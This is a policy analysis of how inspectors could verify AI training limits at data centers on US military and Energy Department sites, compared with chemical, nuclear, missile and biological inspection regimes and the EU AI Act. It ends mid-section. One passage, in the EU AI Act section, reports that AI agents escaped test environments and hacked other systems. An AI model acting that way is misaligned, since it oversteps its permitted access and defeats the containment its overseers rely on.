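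In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, but Oak Ridge includes a plant that makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons, and Savannah River supplies the weapons' tritium, a gas that increases their yield. The sites are large, though. Savannah River covers about 310 square miles, so a data center there could be miles from anything secret.

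A third order, from May 2025, comes closest to giving a commercial data center official military status. Executive Order 14299, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), is mainly about reactors. It requires the Army to have one running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and the energy secretary to start a process for designating some AI data centers as "critical defense facilities". To qualify, a data center must be located at an Energy Department facility or "operated in coordination with" one.

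Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary designates facilities that are critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. If the president declares a grid emergency, over a cyberattack on the power system, for example, the secretary can order utilities to protect or restore the supply to these facilities. The facilities' owners pay the extra cost. The designation does not bar foreign visitors or require anyone inside to have a clearance.

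It could make power records harder for an inspector to get, because the same section restricts the release of sensitive information about important grid equipment, and a government might cite those restrictions. But they mainly cover information that companies give to federal agencies, and a meter reading from inside the data center differs from a map of the substations that feed it.

An ordinary commercial site could qualify under the order, because a data center "operated in coordination with" a national laboratory might be hundreds of miles from it. But the secretary can designate a data center "in whole or in part". Designating only the halls that do government work would be much more useful to an inspector, because it would show in advance which halls the government considered important to defense. The order names no data center, and it is unclear whether the department has designated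 any since.

### The Army's plans for Fort Bliss and Dugway

On March 26, 2026, the Army conditionally chose two companies to build commercial data centers on its land. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in El Paso, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The companies would pay for everything, including the eventual removal of the data centers, according to the Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that the leases would last 50 years.

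A spokesperson confirmed to the news site Truthout that the Army wants computing power instead of cash rent (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would use its share for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making software. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Carlyle would use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss for its business and the military would have "a more secure portion of the data center". This is the clearest public evidence that the government intends to put military and commercial AI in the same facility.

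Military and commercial computing may be less mixed than they sound, because each site covers about two square miles, which leaves plenty of room for a separate military building with its own fence. The secure portion also might not hold classified data. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, gave the example of a database of every soldier's pay and benefits, which is sensitive but unlikely to be classified. Software for choosing targets would be more likely to be classified. If the secure portion held secret data, the Pentagon's cloud rules would require dedicated infrastructure for it, as they do in the secret-level cloud regions.

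The larger the Army's share of each data center, the more an inspector would miss by staying out of that share. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* reported that the Army would be entitled to a percentage of each facility's capacity, but did not give the percentage. Army officials want Fort Bliss to reach 3 gigawatts by 2029, more than El Paso's electric utility can generate today. Five percent of that would be 150 megawatts, about the grid power of xAI's first Colossus site and enough to train a capable model.

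The rent alone might buy far less. The leasing law requires the military to receive at least the fair market value of the lease. If the Fort Bliss land is worth $100,000 an acre and rents for 6% of its value each year, the Army would be owed about $8 million a year. That would pay for fewer than 500 AI chips running all year at $2 an hour each. The Army may well bargain for more, or pay for extra capacity, but the land's value alone is no reason to expect a huge military wing.

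Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips, in different places, could carry out a large training run together. A closed room with that many chips might therefore worry inspectors, though most would not worry about one with 500.

There is also some reason to doubt the 3-gigawatt figure. The first phase would be about 100 megawatts, and in a May letter to the Army secretary, Escobar (2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*) put the full project at closer to 2.5 gigawatts. Dugway would reportedly have about 1 gigawatt. Bisnow cites a Financial Times estimate of $2 billion for each project. Meta is building a 1-gigawatt data center elsewhere in El Paso for $10 billion, and at that rate $2 billion would pay for about 200 megawatts. The two budgets may not cover the same things, but the later phases need much more money.

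### Whether anyone has signed a lease or moved in

The Army said in March that neither deal was final. In late April, officials told reporters they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. Escobar's letter, dated May 21, describes an environmental review that would begin once the two sides signed a term sheet, so they apparently had not signed one yet. In mid-October, Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, still described the Fort Bliss data center as planned, although construction was underway at two private sites nearby. The Dugway project was still a proposal when a Goshute tribe opposed it over groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*.

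The two most recent accounts conflict. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026), from late November, reported that the companies and the Army had not finalized a lease, though that may have been the situation in March. In These Times reported in December that the Army had leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle, and cited another reporter's view that two of the base projects are real deals. The reported lease could be a loose reference to the March selection, or the Army could have signed during the autumn without much publicity. The Army wants the first part of Fort Bliss running by the end of 2027, so if it hasn't signed, it will have to soon.

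None of these accounts names a frontier developer as a tenant. Carlyle is an investment firm and CyrusOne rents out data center space, so both will presumably look for customers. Few companies can use a gigawatt of computing, and the obvious candidates are frontier developers and the big cloud companies.

Companies can evidently still build off military land, even in the region where the Army's plans are most advanced. OpenAI and Oracle are building a $165 billion campus, Project Jupiter, outside the base and across the state line in New Mexico. Oracle plans to power it with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Together, Project Jupiter and Meta's site account for about 3.45 gigawatts of private development around El Paso, and an inspector could visit both without entering Fort Bliss.

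### Proposals for other bases

Seventeen more bases are candidates for similar projects, although most of the plans are at an early stage.

| Sites | Developer | What the military wants in return | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Carlyle and CyrusOne | A share of the computing capacity | Conditional selection in March 2026, with the status of the leases unclear |
| Nine more Army sites | Not yet chosen | Rent, in cash or in kind, and more reliable power | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
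| Eight Air Force and Space Force sites | Private owners | Cash or in-kind payment, and first refusal on power in an outage | Mostly at the bidding or assessment stage by the latest account |

In November, the Army invited proposals for its nine sites, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army will consider a power plant, with or without a data center, but not a data center alone. According to EconoTimes, the Army wants reliable energy and a better financial return on its land.

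These terms are quite different from those at Fort Bliss, where the Army wants computing. A data center at Fort Bragg might have no military customers, and the Army would be only its landlord and perhaps a customer of its power plant. An inspector would then need to consider the rest of the base, but not a secret hall inside the building.

The Air Force's approach is similar. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states that private companies would own and run the data centers, and that the Air Force would accept cash. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese-language article by 李 that draws partly on the Financial Times, lists the candidate sites. They include Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force tests new aircraft, and Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, which has a missile defense radar. A government would have good reason to worry about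 Chinese inspectors at either base, even if the data center there did only commercial work.

The same article reports that the Army's long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data and a power supply. If the Army achieves this, Fort Bliss could be a model for later projects. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the March selections "the first of many, many projects".

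### Getting an inspector onto a base

A base commander controls who enters, and American courts have given commanders a lot of discretion. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a commander's decision to bar a cook from a Navy site in Washington without a hearing, although she worked for a private company that ran the cafeteria. The owner of a data center on a base might therefore be willing to admit an inspector but unable to get one through the gate.

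If the US had agreed to inspections, the president could order the commander of Fort Bliss to let the inspectors in. The commander's authority over who enters the base is a bigger problem for short-notice visits, because a few hours of checks at the gate might give someone time to stop a training run or delete its records.

The layout of Fort Bliss could make inspection easier. The proposed site is at the edge of the base, next to a fence and close to a highway, and an immigration detention camp already occupies the neighboring land. Army representatives told Escobar that they couldn't put the data center deeper inside the base because it might interfere with training and testing. The Army therefore has its own reasons to keep the data center away from its sensitive activities, and a gate onto the public road would let visitors reach it without crossing the base.

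Escobar, who represents the people living near the site, asked the Army to consider moving the data center farther from their homes. Because Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island, she doubted that this was the only suitable land. Moving the data center deeper into the base could spare the neighbors some noise and pollution, but inspectors would then have to travel through an active training area.

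The Army has accepted some foreign involvement on leased base land. In January it awarded a contract to Hanwha Defense USA, a Korean-owned company, to build a $1.3 billion munitions factory on leased land at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, one of the nine sites in the November invitation. South Korea is an ally, and the Army chose Hanwha for its own purposes, so admitting Chinese inspectors would be a much bigger step. Still, if a foreign-owned company can make ammunition on an Army base, a commercial data center's location on a base is a weak reason to keep all foreigners out of it.

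The Army's stronger argument would be the need to protect the data center itself. Taylor said of the military's servers that "we have to protect those servers", and gave this as a reason for building on bases. As of May, the Army had not finished assessing how to defend the Fort Bliss site against terrorism and other attacks. Escobar asked for a classified briefing on the threats. If the assessments led to tighter controls around the whole site, the commercial halls would also be harder to visit, even if the only sensitive computing was in a building at the other end. Under the November invitation, by contrast, developers would manage security for their own projects, which could give the owner more freedom to admit visitors.

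Power supply is a less obvious difficulty. Scher and Thiergart also advise against mixing AI chips with other power-hungry computing, because an inspector who relied on a data center's total power use couldn't tell them apart. A plant that supplied both a base and a data center would cause some of the same confusion, mainly while the data center was small. A bigger problem is that with a private plant, the inspector might have only the operator's figures. El Paso Electric, the utility, has no obvious reason to help Carlyle or the Army hide a training run, so its records would be a useful check on theirs. In April the Army had not decided whether to connect the data center to the utility's grid or rely on a private plant.

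Shared sites would also weaken the American position in negotiations. If the Army runs military AI at Fort Bliss on the same site as Carlyle's customers, China can cite that arrangement in answer to complaints about Chinese military-civil fusion, and can more easily justify closing a shared data center of its own to inspectors.

The Army could prevent much of this trouble by requiring in the leases an entrance from a public road, a separate building for military work, and separate electricity meters. These would cost much less to include before construction than to add afterwards. The March announcement mentions none of them. A 50-year lease signed now would last until about 2076.

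## What inspection treaties and laws allow a state to withhold

The agreement authorizing an inspection would determine what the US could withhold from inspectors at a data center like the one the Army wants at Fort Bliss. No such agreement exists for AI, but governments have dealt with the same problem at chemical plants, nuclear laboratories and missile factories. Those agreements differ greatly in how much the host may withhold, who decides, and what the host must give inspectors in return.

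### Routine inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is probably the closest precedent, because many of the sites it covers belong to private companies doing ordinary business. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Governments declare the plants that produce or use such chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them to check the declarations. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014. By then it had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

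The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) sets the rules for OPCW inspections in the United States. The government notifies the owner in writing, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must grant one promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, who may not send samples abroad for analysis.

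The act also keeps pricing, personnel and research data from inspectors unless the convention requires access. A chemical inspector can usually manage without research data because the job is to check which chemicals are in the tanks. At an AI company, training code and workload logs might both count as research data. An AI law with the same clause could therefore block much of what an inspector needs, even without a national security exemption.

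### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections because routine visits can't settle suspicions about undeclared sites. Under its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request an inspection of any place under another member's control, including a military base, and the host must permit it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, with neither the accuser nor the accused taking part in the decision.

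The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars nationals of both countries from the inspection team. If China requested an inspection in Texas, no Chinese inspector would go. China could propose an observer, whom the US could turn down, although the final report would record the refusal. For a site that the host has never declared, the inspection runs to this timetable:

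| Deadline | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after landing | The host has brought the team to the boundary, where the team begins its own watch on the exits |
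| 72 hours after reaching the boundary | Any dispute about the boundary ends, and the host's version stands |
| 108 hours after landing | The host has let the team inside |

A host could stop a training run and wipe its records in four and a half days, but it could hardly remove a hall full of chips while inspectors were logging the trucks. Inspectors are not allowed to search people on their way out, so an engineer could leave with a copy of the weights in a pocket. This kind of procedure would enforce a limit on chips much better than a limit on what a model can do.

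The timetable is faster for plants the host has already declared. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before it enters can last no more than three hours. An AI agreement could similarly speed up inspections by having each country list its large data centers in advance.

Once the team is inside, managed access begins. The host and the inspectors negotiate over each place the inspectors want to see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a sample of the buildings instead of visiting them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room.

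In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector view a room from the doorway. The host has a right to protect its national security but may not use that right to conceal a breach of the convention.

This arrangement is weak because nobody at the site can overrule the host. If an officer insists that a locked room holds only radar equipment, the inspectors can ask for other evidence and keep arguing, but they can't enter without permission. Any remedy comes later, through the final report, which goes to every member and has to assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred. A host could probably close one room without consequences if it explained the reason well, but it would have much more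 to justify if it closed nine buildings out of ten.

### The president's power to refuse

The 1998 act allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the US if he decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security, a power that the convention does not provide for. He can refuse even if the facility has no defense contract or classified room, and he does not have to find that the threat is likely. This section of the act also does not require him to offer the inspectors other evidence. The exception remains in the US Code, as published by GovInfo.

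This is very hard to reconcile with the convention, which lets a host restrict what inspectors see but requires it to let them inside the boundary. The exception begins with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", and a president who took them seriously would rarely use it, but the president would decide whether a denial met that condition. Under international law, a country can't excuse breaking a treaty by citing its own statute, so a denial could be lawful at home and still breach the convention.

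Congress had good reason to worry that a hostile country could request an inspection in order to spy. The Executive Council can stop such a request only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so, so the inspection would go ahead if eleven declined. But every other country can pass the same law, and if they all did, the right to request a challenge inspection would be worth very little.

The site's owner can also refuse a challenge inspection. The government then needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant requirement is easier to defend than the president's veto. But it might be harder to overcome, because the accusing country's evidence could come from spies or satellites that it won't discuss in an American court.

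Defense contractors have the same protection. Under the act, the government may not require a company to give up its constitutional rights regarding these inspections as a condition of a federal contract. If an AI law copied that rule, the Pentagon couldn't require consent to foreign inspection in its agreement with OpenAI. The company could then turn inspectors away, at least until a judge issued a warrant, without any official having to claim that the inspection would expose a secret.

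None of this has had a real test. No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so no president had had the chance to deny one. In the convention's early years, the US repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW had completed a trial challenge inspection in the US by August 2001, but a host that volunteers for an exercise has little reason to hide anything.

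Members that suspect a violation have preferred gentler methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes responses ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. The OPCW has also sent special missions to countries including Syria, Iraq and Britain. The unused right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, because a government that builds a secret plant can't be sure nobody will ask to see it. But the convention's long record of successful inspections comes from sites that governments had declared.

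### The exclusion in American nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The US, as one of the five recognized nuclear powers, has no duty to admit the agency's inspectors. President Johnson still offered in 1967 to accept inspection of American civilian sites, partly to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage.

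The US widened that offer in January 2009, when its Additional Protocol took effect. The protocol requires the US to declare more of its civilian nuclear work and to accept visits at short notice, usually 24 hours. It follows the IAEA's standard text almost exactly, but lets the US exclude any inspection that would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US nuclear regulator, says the earlier inspection agreement had a similar clause.

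The US alone decides what the exclusion covers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) describes this as "sole discretion" and leaves each decision to the department whose secrets are involved. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) explains that the government owes the IAEA no justification. The protected places the paper lists include military bases and contractor-owned facilities whose defense work is critical to American military superiority. A data center that served the Pentagon could easily fit that description.

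Congress then made part of the exclusion compulsory. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* forbids officials to declare any current or former Pentagon or Energy Department site that is "of direct national security significance", or to let the IAEA inspect it. Officials cannot allow a visit to such a site even if they think it would be harmless and diplomatically useful.

*National security exclusion*, a section of the Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS), covers cases where a contractor notifies the Pentagon that it has to report an activity under the protocol. The program manager must then either work out whether and how the IAEA could have access, or justify the exclusion in writing to the government office that handles treaties. An AI agreement could adopt this procedure and also require that inspectors receive an unclassified version of the justification. That would at least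 stop a government from excluding a site without thinking about it first.

#### How the US used the exclusion

As written, the exclusion could let the United States withhold everything the agreement covers. The first American declaration suggests that officials used it much more narrowly. The 266-page draft became public in May 2009, when the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted it on its website. According to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, several departments, including the Pentagon, had screened the list for anything of direct national security significance. The draft still described civilian work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and gave the building and vault numbers for enriched uranium at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee.

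The US left particular activities off the list but kept the civilian work at the same sites on it. Officials from three of the agencies told the GAO that publication did not appear to have damaged national security, though they agreed that so much detail in one document was sensitive. The White House also had to certify to Congress that every agency with a security interest in a declared site had examined it.

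The Senate committee explained that where civilian and secret work share a site, the US may choose managed access instead of excluding inspectors if officials decide that managed access would protect the secrets. The permitted measures, which include covering equipment and logging off computers, are nearly word for word those of the chemical convention. If these measures keep inspectors from doing their job, Commerce Department rules in the eCFR require the American hosts to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

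A state may forbid some measurements even at sites it might let inspectors visit. The committee reported that the US would not let the IAEA collect environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites, where traces of material could reveal a lot about past work. A state hosting AI inspectors might similarly let them count chips but not attach anything to the network.

This is still a weaker precedent than it looks, because the inspectors were never trying to catch the US cheating. The American protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop better tools for use in other countries, according to NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. The US may legally have nuclear weapons, so an excluded building hides nothing that the agreement forbids. If an AI agreement limited American training runs, an excluded building could hide a run that broke the limit.

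Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran parts of a secret weapons program close to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. If the host state alone decided what to exclude from inspection, a cheating government would have a lawful way to keep inspectors out of similar sites.

Russia and China withhold far more from nuclear inspectors than the US does, even though the US has a national security exclusion. Uribe and colleagues found that both countries dropped the articles on inspectors' visits from their protocols, which leaves little besides written reports about dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. China might start from a similar position in a negotiation about data centers.

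### Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the private contractor Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles.

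The contractor Hercules was still doing sensitive military work there, including making motors for the Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. This gave the US about as strong a reason as a state could have to keep Soviet inspectors out, but it accepted them, and they lived in a nearby suburb.

The arrangement worked partly because the inspectors stayed at the edge of the plant. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or one of its main parts. They had no general right to walk around the production lines, so each side learned what left the other's plant but very little about how it was made. At Votkinsk, where the Soviets were assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, the Americans could also take X-ray images of what came out.

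Inspectors outside a data center could help to check how many chips are in the building, because chips have to come in through the gate, but they could miss a finished model, which can leave through a cable.

Reciprocity mattered too. The US wanted inspectors at Votkinsk because the Soviets could have hidden banned missiles among the permitted ones. The US had no plant that raised the same suspicion, so the treaty gave the Soviets access to a former production site at Magna instead. The Reagan administration thought access to Votkinsk was worth allowing Soviet inspectors into Magna.

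Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found the same willingness when the two countries told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and when they applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. Baker concluded that fears about secrecy at AI sites could become as manageable as those in nuclear arms control, but only if someone first developed secure ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, which missile inspectors never had to do.

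A defense contract, or even a production line for nuclear missiles, has not kept inspectors out when both governments wanted a treaty.

### The rejected biological weapons protocol

In 2001 the US rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and its members had been negotiating the protocol since 1995. The draft would have required countries to declare their main biodefense programs and certain industrial sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets.

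On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the US would not accept the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch cheaters and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

The national security concern was mostly about biodefense. To develop vaccines and detectors, American laboratories study the same germs that an attacker would use, and inspectors might learn which ones the country was least ready for. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed several secret projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial equipment to see how easily a terrorist could do it. Officials told the newspaper that keeping such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Critics thought that parts of the work came close to breaking the convention,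 so secrecy also protected the government from legal criticism.

Drug companies objected for a separate reason, which was that inspectors might take valuable microbes. A microbe that a company has spent years improving can be very valuable, and a rival needs only a few living cells to grow its own supply. Model weights are also valuable and easy to reproduce from a single copy. Makers of industrial chemicals had less to fear from an inspection of their tanks, and their main American trade association had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention.

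Secrecy alone doesn't explain the decision, because the US had accepted similar risks four years earlier when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. This time the Bush administration expected less benefit. It doubted that visits would find anything, because a laboratory can grow dangerous germs in ordinary equipment and clean it within hours. Supporters of the protocol replied that American negotiators had themselves worked to weaken the inspections, and that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.

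AI falls somewhere between missiles and germs in how easily it can be inspected. A frontier training run needs a huge building and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have something to find, as they did at Votkinsk. But the trained model can be copied as easily as a microbe. A government that thought inspections would reliably catch a rival's secret training runs might accept the risk to its own secrets, while one that doubted this could repeat Mahley's argument almost unchanged.

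### The EU AI Act and models with two uses

The EU's AI Act already allows a foreign authority to demand access to an American developer's models. The act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies to both public and private organizations.

The word "exclusively" means that a developer can't exempt its public model from the law by also selling it to an army. The act's preamble states that a system sold for both civilian and military purposes must comply. If a defense ministry buys a civilian product and uses it only for defense, that use is exempt, but the company's sales to everyone else are not. The act therefore still covers OpenAI's consumer products in Europe, even though the company's models also run on the Pentagon's networks.

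If Anthropic offered Claude Gov, a separate version of its product for governments, in Europe only to defense ministries, it would probably be exempt from the EU AI Act. But the act's military exemption mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas its research exemptions mention both systems and models. Read literally, the military exemption therefore doesn't cover general-purpose models, which are subject to the act's main duties for frontier developers. A court might well extend the exemption to a general-purpose model that a company had trained solely for an army.

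The EU looks at what each product is for, so a model with both military and civilian uses is still covered by the law because of its civilian use. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that a defense contract makes the whole company a security site.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions don't give the Commission a right to enter data centers, and it could not enforce such a right in the United States. Its power over American companies depends on their wanting to sell in Europe.

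The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

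Neither company appears to have invoked national security in response, and there is no public sign that the US government has done so for them. Some lawyers have instead raised an objection about research, arguing that the act doesn't apply to testing a model before its release, which would put these incidents beyond the Commission's reach. Defense contracts seem to have made no difference so far, since the Commission has put its questions to both companies, although one has a growing classified business and the Pentagon has blacklisted the other.

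That could change if the Commission asked for something closer to military work, such as the code for a government version or the results of tests that the Pentagon helped design. The US would then have a much better reason to object. EU governments have a stronger legal position than the US, because the EU's founding treaties let a member state withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could cite that rule to protect a French developer that supplied its army, but the US would have to rely on diplomacy or its own laws.

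### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The US, under President Biden, signed it the day it opened. The treaty commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its exemptions are much wider than the EU's.

The treaty does not cover matters of national defense. Governments also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, although they must still respect international law and their democratic institutions in carrying them out. "Related to" is a much easier test to meet than "exclusively". A government could argue that training a commercial model relates to national security because the military will later use it. The Justice Department made a similar argument about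 xAI's data center in Mississippi.

The breadth of the security clause matters less than it would in an arms treaty, because this treaty doesn't provide for inspectors. Each government reports to the others on what it has done and sets up its own oversight. Negotiators who wanted a security clause for an inspection agreement might still copy the wording, since dozens of governments accepted it in 2024. In an agreement that limited AI training, those two words could exempt almost every large data center in the US.

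## Whether a site with classified work can be inspected without exposing it

At a chemical plant, managed access can be as simple as letting inspectors look from the doorway into a room they may not enter. Inspectors would learn very little this way in a data center, because chips training a forbidden model look the same as chips answering an analyst's questions. Some researchers think inspectors could get better evidence, and could check a site with classified work if they and its owner plan for it.

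Harack, Trager and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this case in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. They concluded that states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

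In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a cheater could get around the technical ones until research improves them. Nobody appears to have tested any of the technical methods in a working classified data center.

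### How much a closed hall could hide

Suppose a commercial campus draws 1 gigawatt and the military has a closed hall that uses 1% of it, or 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In training, each chip might perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hall could perform:

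10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 7.8 million ≈ 3×10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on developers to report this figure and has no independent technical way to check it.

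The result changes in proportion to the hall's share of the campus:

| Share of the campus | Power | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1 MW | 100 | 3×10²³ | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 1 MW | 1,000 | 3×10²⁴ | 10 months |
| 1% | 10 MW | 10,000 | 3×10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 5% | 50 MW | 50,000 | 1.6×10²⁶ | 6 days |
| 10% | 100 MW | 100,000 | 3×10²⁶ | 3 days |

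Newer chips do more work per watt, so a hall full of them would reach the threshold sooner.

How much this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals. The strictest is in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 320 chips, using 0.03% of the campus's power, could reach that limit in 90 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. A closed hall could reach that in 90 days only if it had about a third of the campus.

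The AI use that the Pentagon has disclosed for Maven on the top-secret network would probably need only one or two megawatts, so the military may not need 10. A 2-megawatt hall would take almost five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, so it could still be used to cheat, though slowly.

### Counting chips and watching the doors

In the simplest method Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares where its AI chips are. Inspectors then visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras to make sure nobody adds, removes or rewires chips. Scher and Thiergart rated counting the chips as highly feasible within a year, and Ansari also thinks physical inspection could be deployed now.

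Cameras inside a classified hall would film cleared staff and possibly their screens. An inspector could avoid this by counting the chips at the loading dock before they are installed, and then watching the doors. The inspector would learn the hall's capacity and when the military expanded it, but nothing about the work. If the exact capacity was also secret, the host could declare a maximum and have the inspector count deliveries until the hall was full.

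That last arrangement has a flaw, since a full hall reveals its capacity. A host could avoid this by declaring a limit well above what it planned to install, but the inspector would then have to assume that the full declared amount was installed.

Remote checks are less useful here because a chip on an air-gapped network can't answer a server on the internet. Location checks time a chip's replies to several servers to show roughly where it is, since the delay limits how far away it can be. These checks would confirm the location of every chip on the campus except the ones in the closed hall. Ansari expects the software for them to be ready soon and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could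 be in place in about a year.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Counting the chips at a site doesn't show what they are doing. Compute accounting tries to establish this by tracking how the chips' total time is used. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the inspector confirms enough of the entries for the two to work out whether a forbidden training run could fit in the unconfirmed time.

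A campus with a million chips has about 2.2 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million of them, or 0.3%. To rule out such a run, the inspector has to account for 99.7% of the campus's chip-hours. If a closed hall holds 1% of the chips, this is impossible even when every record for the other 99% is accurate. The hall's operator could fix this by accounting for about two-thirds of the hall's chip-hours, but would have to give the inspector evidence about classified jobs.

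#### Re-running a sample of jobs

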